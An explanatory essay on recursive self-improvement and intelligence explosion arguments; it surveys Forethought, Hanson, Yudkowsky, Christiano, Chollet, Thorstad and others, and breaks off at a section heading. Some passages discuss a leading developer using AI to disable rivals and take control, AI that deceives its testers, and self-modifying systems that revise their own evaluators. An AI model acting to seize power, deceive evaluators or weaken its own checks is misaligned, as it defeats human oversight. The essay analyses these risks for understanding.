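Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote before large language models existed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson updated the argument about speed to fit current AI development in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that the supply of chips stops growing once AI can do every task in AI research and development, and ask whether better software alone could then make progress faster and faster.

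Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, a company with enough chips to train a leading model could probably use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. A company that trained an automated researcher could then put the equivalent of millions of top human researchers to work.

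The first such systems might be much less efficient. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency to improve soon afterwards. They estimate that the computing power AI software needed for the same result was already halving about every six months. With the extra researchers, they roughly guess that it would halve every month or two.

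A simple model in the Forethought report illustrates what could happen next. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half. As long as each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and the model predicts infinite progress by the end of the eighth month. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

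Progress would slow as it neared physical limits, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the first automated researchers would already be close to those limits. Even if each doubling took longer than the last, progress could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The main obstacles are the limited supply of chips for experiments and the time that training takes. But better algorithms would reduce the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms could also shorten training. If they became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a tenfold gain to build a larger model and the remaining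 threefold gain to cut a two-month run to twenty days. Eth and Davidson call both obstacles open questions. They think a software-driven explosion is fairly likely if chips stay fixed and people do not intervene, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

### From a month's lead to a monopoly

The Forethought report says little about who would gain from an explosion, apart from a warning that one developer could pull far ahead at short notice, but its simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose two companies follow the accelerating path and one starts a month after the other. Three months after the leader starts, each has doubled its efficiency once. After seven and a half months, the leader has doubled nine times and the follower five times. The follower is still only a month behind, but the leader made four doublings in that month, so its software is 16 times as efficient.

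Companies usually catch up by hiring a rival's staff, reading published papers or studying released products, all of which take time. A new employee has to leave the old job first, and a team that learns of a new method still has to reproduce it and perhaps train a model with it. If this takes three months, the knowledge is still useful when the leader is improving slowly, but during a fast takeoff it may be several generations out of date by then. The leader also has less reason to publish or sell a method that it can use at once to find a better one.

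If the leader did nothing with this lead, the follower would start to close the gap once the leader's progress slowed near physical limits. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use its advantage while it was still ahead, for example to disable rival systems or take control of the chips they need. The argument therefore depends on premises about research, competition and power.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
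|---|---|
| AI can do the whole research job | People remain the bottleneck |
| Each gain makes up for the growing difficulty of the next | Progress speeds up for a while, then slows |
| Software gains do not have to wait for new chips or long training runs | Growth may continue, but over years |
| The leader's head start is long compared with the takeoff | Several projects take off together |
| Methods do not leak during the takeoff | The explosion is fast but shared |
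| The leader can turn better AI into power over its rivals | The leader is richer or more capable, but not dominant |

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could win even without a fast takeoff, though Kokotajlo later said his argument contained a big mistake. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion would need about a 100-fold gain. That is still enormous, but large budgets make the premise about power easier to satisfy than it was in 2014.

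### The objection that no insight has ever done this

No company has ever gained control of the world economy through one technical insight. Hanson, who had worked in AI for nine years, wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had never seen the choice between reasonable system designs make a huge difference.

Eth and Davidson reply that their argument needs only the ordinary improvements that AI companies already make, provided that each one helps to produce the next. It does not need a great insight or a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky replies that history contains no comparable case, because an AI company's product could do the inventing. A company that invented a better loom still needed people of ordinary ability to invent the next one, so the loom did not increase the company's capacity to invent.

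These replies support a fast explosion better than they support one confined to a single project. Several competent companies can find ordinary improvements at about the same time, and if each has automated researchers, each can have its own explosion. In Yudkowsky's version, the leader had an algorithm that nobody else had. Without such an algorithm, the leader's only advantages are its head start, its chips and whatever it can keep secret.

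## The case for gradual improvement across many developers

Hanson accepted that AI could make growth much faster. In 2008 he expected the world economy to move to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times higher, over several years sometime in the next century. But he doubted that a single project would account for most of that growth. In this view, "gradual" means that improvement comes in many steps from many developers, and it could still be very fast.

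### The company that kept its tools

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagines a company named UberTool whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements and uses them to make still better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, yet he counts only three occasions when growth sped up suddenly and permanently: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

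Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool also depends on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

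Engelbart's failure is only one case, and his tools, unlike an automated researcher, could not invent anything themselves.

### Why improvements spread

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round brings more resources for the next. It shrinks when firms buy parts from each other, because the winner's suppliers gain too. It also shrinks when information leaks, especially if rivals share technical standards and can use what they learn. He thinks farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. Developers who feared being left behind could exchange shares in each other's companies or agree to share some of their knowledge.

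In a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that people who write about the future imagine space colonies, factories and AIs that are as self-sufficient as a small tribe. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead. An AI company that cut itself off would have to replace the mathematics, software and chip designs it now gets from other people.

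Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what makes an AI good. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that developers can add or exchange. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, the whole industry can improve quickly without one project leaving the others behind. A runaway project would need one deep architectural insight after another. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even that would be far too little for a small project to overtake the world.

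Hanson's record since then is mixed. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but developers now train language models in a similar way. The data are largely human writing, though, which is consistent with his claim that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and today's models were not built that way. He was more accurate about shared standards. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ too much for developers to trade what their systems had learned, whereas the leading models now share a basic network design.

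Hanson also expected progress to come from many small improvements, and research on efficiency supports him. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. They attribute this largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind language models. This is stronger evidence for many steps than for many developers, since one company could make a long series of small improvements in private.

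In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson wrote that three things are each rare: advances that come in very large lumps, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If they were independent, all three together would be much rarer. But a forum comment on the essay pointed out that the first two probably occur together, because an AI able to improve itself could produce both.

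### Automated research without a self

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, gives a fuller account of how AI could improve AI without any system rewriting itself. It argues against picturing AI as a single self-improving agent that does everything. Hanson's 1999 essay had criticized Drexler for imagining something similar in manufacturing, with factories that made nearly everything they needed.

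Drexler starts with existing research and development. Developers can automate its separate tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data, training models and testing them, one at a time. He calls a system that performs such a task a service. It receives a request, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, and returns a result. Suppose a testing service finds that a model handles long documents badly. A design service suggests a change, a training service produces a new version, and the testing service compares it with the old one. The old model has not changed itself, and none of the services needs a lasting goal of its own.

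The process is still recursive because developers can use the better models to improve the design, training and testing services, which then speeds up AI research as a whole. AI can also create new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost anything people want done. Drexler therefore expects the collection as a whole to have general intelligence and sees no need for one agent that has all of it. Developers can inspect the work whenever one service passes it to another, and at some of these points they can switch suppliers.

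But passing work between services takes time and loses information, so a general agent may do the job better. AI companies have partly moved toward general agents, using the same models for coding, data preparation and testing, and letting agents work for hours. They also run many copies on separate assignments, which is closer to Drexler's picture. However, a company whose model can do all the tasks has less reason to buy services from others.

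### Weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects someone to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the more powerful one. The slightly worse version would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the better one. Whoever then built the better system would face rivals whose systems were nearly as good.

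In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano makes the claim testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be very fast by historical standards. It would also bring large effects earlier than a fast takeoff would, because weaker AI would change the economy before the most powerful systems existed. World output still grows by only a few percent a year, so the prediction remains untested.

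The usual counterexample to gradual improvement is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans built a technological civilization. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump while the traits under selection changed slowly. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily. This is a good answer for abilities that developers measure and sell, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to produce, such as deceiving the people who test a model.

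A system nearly as capable as another may also have a much smaller effect. A self-driving car that is slightly too unreliable for regulators to approve earns almost nothing, but a small improvement could put millions of cars on the road. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they did not find an intelligence explosion plausible but expected the economy to double every year or two. They emphasized more hardware and complementary innovations, the other inventions and changes that a new technology needs before it is widely useful.

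### Co-improvement

Hanson and Christiano were mostly making predictions. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, instead recommend that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, and stop treating the removal of people as the goal. They call this co-improvement. Human researchers help make the AI more capable, and the AI helps them find better ideas and understand more.

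For example, people and AI would choose a problem together, write a benchmark for it, propose methods and design an experiment. The AI could then examine thousands of individual failures, and both would use the results to decide what to try next. Weston and Foerster propose measuring how well models collaborate at each step and training them to do it better. They expect effort on collaboration to improve it, just as developers' great effort on coding produced better coding models.

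They give two reasons why this would be faster than pursuing full autonomy. First, AI cannot yet do all of AI research, and people and AI are currently good at different things, so a combined team can make progress before AI can do the research alone. Second, the largest past advances took long human effort and many dead ends. Researchers had to find both a new method and the right data, as when the network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Better research partners could shorten the search for the next such combination.

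Weston and Foerster argue that gradual improvement is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a mistake and change direction. An autonomous system with a badly specified goal might "solve" AI in a way that ignored human needs. They also think AI could help correct its own weaknesses. In their view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, work partly because models fail to recognize the trick. They favor publishing results so that others can check and build on them, with limits where openness could cause harm.

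The case for co-improvement is stronger on safety than on speed. Weston and Foerster argue for it but report no experiment comparing mixed teams with autonomous ones. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so the advantage of a mixed team may not last, and competing companies may then drop human review. They also expect successful co-improvement to eventually produce a superintelligence able to improve itself, which would make it a safer route to autonomous self-improvement, not a permanent alternative. A single company could also practise co-improvement in secret, so the gains would spread only through the commitment to openness.

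### What the gradual view predicts

If this view is right, there should be visible warning, because for years before any system could overpower its rivals, weaker systems would raise output, displace some kinds of work and cause smaller accidents. In a fast intelligence explosion inside one project, the most important changes could happen before outsiders had seen much. Even in a gradual takeoff, economic statistics may be a poor warning sign, because a company can use a powerful model internally long before it affects national output.

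Several developers should also stay close in ability. A fixed delay leaves followers further behind as research accelerates, so they would have to copy faster to keep up. That is possible, since an AI that can run experiments can also help reproduce a rival's method. But Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could stay level with one another while all of them left humans behind. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking people would endanger those institutions.

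The third prediction is a market where specialists sell data, tools, designs and finished cognitive work to many developers. Genewein and colleagues expect much of this work to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defense, where having the strongest model may matter. Competition between AI developers could be another exception, because cheap access to older abilities would not give followers the leader's newest ones.

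### The input a leader need not buy

Companies trade partly because they cannot do everything themselves. They hire researchers trained elsewhere and use other people's discoveries. Yudkowsky's strongest reply to Hanson is that a company with automated researchers could supply both itself. In his example, these researchers are programs running 10,000 times as fast as people, so a 50-minute lead would equal nearly a year of human research. If their first discovery made them 50% faster, they would also make every later discovery sooner.

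Yudkowsky accepts that this advantage would not grow much if each group got most of its research from outside. But with enough automated labor, even a small internal share could become important. Suppose a company's own researchers account for 10% of its progress and outside work for 90%. Doubling the internal research would make total progress only 10% faster, but multiplying it by 100 would make total progress almost 11 times as fast. Rivals would get none of the extra results if the company kept them secret.

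That calculation assumes that a hundred times as many researchers produce a hundred times as much useful research. They could not if most of them were waiting for computing power to run experiments. In that case, the leader would still have to buy chips and electricity, often from companies that also supply its rivals, and would probably have to sell AI services to pay for them.

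## The case that the loop stays bounded

Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI can help build better AI but doubt that the gains would keep growing. Some think discoveries will become too hard to make, while others think AI can improve only at tasks where something outside it checks the results.

### Exponential effort, linear science

The AI researcher François Chollet based his first argument, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), on the history of science. He wrote that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, and that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960. Yet he judged that physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

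He thinks this happens because the first researchers in a field make the easiest important discoveries. To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another with the same total effort available, and each picked the most valuable discoveries they still had enough effort to make. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

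Chollet then replaced the researchers with an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the one before. If each is worth half as much as the last, all the discoveries together can never be worth more than twice the first, so the AI soon stops getting noticeably faster. The tenth discovery is then worth only 1/512 of the first, and progress falls towards zero. Chollet added that exponentially growing computing power could keep progress linear, and that progress might look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

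Chollet's result assumes a finite stock of discoveries that lose value at a constant rate. The rate is not constant in his own simulation, where impact fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second but by only 21% from the second to the third. New fields can also add to the stock, as the invention of the transistor did. Chollet answers that new fields become harder to find too, but he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

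Yudkowsky agreed that science had recently advanced at a roughly steady pace, but he blamed bureaucracy. He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs that could have held it back. This shows that a system with many possible bottlenecks can grow exponentially for a long time, but it does not refute Chollet's reading of history, because economic output is not the same as scientific understanding.

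### Thorstad's challenge on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most careful version of the argument from diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement would keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this second claim is extraordinary and that its supporters have not provided strong enough evidence for it.

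One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won US approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

He also examines Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I². In Bostrom's example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

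Bostrom based his argument for falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer capacity, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Hardware growth is also not a measure of growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

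Other assumptions give much slower growth. A computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a case where a machine's skill at designing machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds the same amount of design skill.

| Speed of improvement | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| Proportional to I² | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
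| Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Proportional to log I | Roughly T log T after time T, barely faster than linear |
| Falls by a constant factor with each discovery | Levels off |

Thorstad objects that supporters of an explosion choose the top rows without good evidence. Even if they were right about the present, the growth might not last. In 1960, a model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026.

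The best reply is that falling research productivity does not have to stop growth. Chips kept improving exponentially even as each doubling became harder, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Automated researchers could supply that extra effort, as in Forethought's model. Thorstad is also arguing against a very strong claim, so his argument could be consistent with AI progress that speeds up sharply for a year and then levels off, which could still have enormous effects.

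Some of his evidence also depends on the choice of scale. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power bring only linear gains in chess ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet made a second argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", much of which Yudkowsky quotes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet held that intelligence is always "part of a broader system" that includes a body, an environment and a culture. As evidence, he wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.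 He concluded that a better artificial brain would achieve little by itself. In his view, creating superhuman AI takes a whole civilization, and civilization has been improving its own tools for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

He also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without patterns, while the real world is full of them. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads works well for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. In the same practical sense, people are more general than octopuses, and an AI could be more general than people.

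Yudkowsky answered the argument about culture by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version had learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any person, without the knowledge that generations of players had built up. Yudkowsky argued that even if an AI needs experience, it does not necessarily need decades of it.

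This is a strong reply to any claim that a single system can never outdo a civilization. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so every game gave AlphaGo Zero a clear signal of whether it had succeeded, and most problems don't provide one.

### Why a loop needs an outside check

A system that learns from its own work has to separate its good results from its bad ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If a reliable checker throws out the wrong answers, the model can train on 70 correct ones. If the model instead grades itself, it might keep 80 answers that it rates as likely to be correct, of which 60 are right and 20 are wrong. A quarter of its training material is then wrong, and training on it makes the model more confident in those mistakes and even less likely to catch them in the next round.

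According to the grounding argument, self-improvement needs information from outside the system. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they accept only valid proofs. Software tests and other experiments with measurable results come next, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. AI judges rank lower, since they make mistakes and a model can learn to exploit them. A model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable check. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement tends to be strongest where the check is strongest, though they describe this as a pattern in the literature and not a measured law.

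In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, researchers had models from three companies criticize and revise their own work ten times without any outside information. The amount of change between versions fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. When the researchers added a single outside check in the third round, the models began to make progress again.

Another danger is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. For example, a fact that appears in one sentence out of a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand sentences. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it, and neither can successors trained only on that model's output. Some researchers consider this a basic limit on closed loops, while others prevent it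 by mixing in real data and filtering what the model produces. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops get worse, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, which soon produces a howl. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and a large group of them may add less variety than its size suggests. He also questions what the "self" in self-improvement includes. If a developer automates the check for one task, the system can improve at that task, but this does not show that it can improve every other part of itself.

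An AI company, however, can get information from outside the loop by running experiments, buying new data, hiring experts and seeing how customers use its products. Salvaggio's comparison is a good warning about agents that learn only from each other, but it applies less to a company that keeps testing its agents' ideas in the world.

Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement convergent, meaning that the system settles towards the best result its fixed evaluator can identify. They conclude that, as far as current evidence shows, collapse, computing power and the need for outside checks still limit open-ended improvement, in which the evaluator can also change. They suggest that mature systems might resemble a growing toolbox of tested methods attached to a model whose basic ability grows much more slowly.

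Almost all their evidence comes from bounded systems, so it cannot show what an open-ended one would do. They also acknowledge that they can see only what the leading companies publish.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study AI's effects on society, emphasize obstacles outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. Narayanan later told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the slow spread of new technologies.

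By July 2026, Narayanan had qualified this view. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework would hold unless something such as recursive self-improvement broke with past patterns. He now takes that possibility seriously, but argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are four different kinds of progress, and that none guarantees another. A company might announce that its AI had built a successor when the AI had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute to AI research would be a much larger achievement.

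Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for people to adapt and for experiments to finish. Factory owners needed about 40 years to reorganize their buildings and workforces around electricity. New medical treatments often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years. Some tasks also have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Weather, for example, is too chaotic to predict precisely a year ahead.

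In a later note on Anthropic's measurements of AI-led research, Narayanan added that a company can automate many tasks without speeding up progress. People may still have to do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

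*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the supposed limits on how fast it can progress. Its most important reply for recursive self-improvement is that an AI company can use a better training method without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect a delay between progress in the laboratory and its wider effects, but weaker reasons to expect slow progress inside the laboratory.

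The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can therefore accept the direction and still reject the timetable.

### What AI's mathematical results change

During 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof step by step. This weakens Chollet's argument from culture. The systems depended on civilization because they learned from human mathematics, but they still went further than the people whose work they learned from.

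The mathematical results also weaken the claim that AI can only recombine familiar ideas. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific inventions, except possibly in a few narrow areas of mathematics. Those exceptions now look much more important. In September, the computer scientist John Thickstun said in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The mathematical results show that AI can make large advances in a field with reliable checks, but they are not direct evidence against Thickstun's claim, which was about AI research.

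Thorstad's argument is weaker now, but it still holds. AI has solved problems that people found too hard, so useful discoveries may run out later than human experience suggested. But these solutions do not show whether each new discovery takes AI more or less effort than the last.

The grounding argument fits the results well. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest, so if the argument is right, mathematics should be one of the first fields where AI has major success. An AI can attempt a huge number of proofs, and the checker will reject the invalid ones. But the checker cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. Mathematicians had already made that choice for the famous problems.

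AI research is harder to check. Researchers may need an expensive experiment to learn whether an idea still works in a much larger model, and they have no automatic test for whether a new line of research deserves several years of work. Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. He doubts that the same process would produce humanlike creativity.

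### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this doubt more directly. Narayanan also took part in the study. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

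The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents first proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

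A lack of feedback cannot fully explain this. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they mostly added caveats to their papers instead. An outside check can show that an approach has failed, but the system still has to find a better one.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result is better evidence about the agents of mid-2026 than about a permanent limit.

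Human review is also an imperfect check. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Science still advances with unreliable reviewers, so automated research may not need perfect ones.

By October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reported more encouraging results. In each of five runs, an agent chose its own research question and produced a complete paper without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop, which is usually lower than that of a leading conference. However, Fujimura had chosen the broad research area after 13 trial runs, in which the agent's topics shifted greatly when one or two sentences of the instructions changed.

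Using AI reviewers also makes the result harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic when judging 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already rated.

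## What self-improving systems have changed in themselves

Yudkowsky expected an AI to redesign the way it thinks, while Hanson expected a long series of small improvements. Many sceptics expect any such series to level off. They disagree partly about what kind of change an AI can make to itself. An incremental self-modification makes a system better at its tasks but doesn't change the method that produces improvements. A fundamental one changes that method, so that later improvements come faster or go further. Researchers have built several systems that modify themselves or the code behind other AI, and the results show how far each kind of change has gone.

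### Three levels and two tests

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguished three levels. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything. For example, a computer virus may scramble its code so that antivirus software doesn't recognize it, but the virus still does the same thing as before.

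Weak self-improvement makes a program better within a fixed framework. A genetic algorithm, for instance, tries variations of a design, keeps those that score best and varies them again. The designs improve, but the rule for varying and choosing them stays the same. Yampolskiy expected the gains to shrink soon after the program had found the easy ones. His example is a program that makes other programs run faster and then processes its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds, because running faster doesn't give it new ways to speed up code.

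In strong self-improvement, each version of a system is better than the last at producing its successor, and the system might replace its algorithm with a completely different one more than once. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. He excluded improvements that come from buying more hardware, such as extra memory, because they make a system run better without making it better at improving itself. A system that designs a faster kind of memory might qualify.

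Two tests follow from these levels: whether a change lasts, and whether it speeds up later improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between improvements that end with the current task, improvements that carry over to later tasks, and changes to the procedures that generate, judge or accept future updates.

### From an answer to a chip

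The easiest thing for a model to change is its current answer. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it. The improvement disappears when the task ends, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the gains level off after a few rounds. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which rewriting mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less to improve faithfulness to the original.

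Changes to the scaffold, such as saved notes or new tools, can last indefinitely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, ReasoningBank, that extracts strategies from attempts a model has judged successful or failed and retrieves them for later tasks.

A system can also change its weights by producing its own training data. SEAL, another system in that survey, writes training examples or instructions for an update and then trains on them. If the updated model does better at its tasks, SEAL receives a reward for what it wrote. It therefore practises improving itself, but the algorithm that turns rewards into new weights stays the same.

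Some systems also change their evaluator, which is riskier. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has already approved, it may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, changes its agents and evaluators together, but only in limited periods, so that the scores stay stable enough to be useful.

The learning algorithm and the architecture (the network's layout) affect everything a model later learns. Programs have searched for better architectures for years, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang count this as weak self-improvement because the search itself follows a fixed procedure. Chips are the slowest to change, and AI has so far designed only parts of them.

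A change outside a model's weights can contribute more to further self-improvement than a change to the weights. A simple notebook of past experiments may help an agent find every later improvement sooner, while new weights may make a model better at chemistry but not at AI research.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a program that starts with a goal, written as a quantity to maximize, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and what is known about its environment. While it works on its task, it also searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it switches.

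The machine compares each rewrite with continuing to search, so that it doesn't accept a mediocre rewrite that would rule out a better one. In theory, this is strong self-improvement, because the search procedure is also part of the code and a rewrite can improve how the machine searches for the next one.

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine would have to ignore some helpful changes because it could not prove that they help. Ordinary uncertainty about what a change will do is a larger obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool may seem useful but confuse the agent on projects it wasn't designed for. Zhang and colleagues consider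 it impossible in practice to prove that most such changes are beneficial.

### Testing instead of proving

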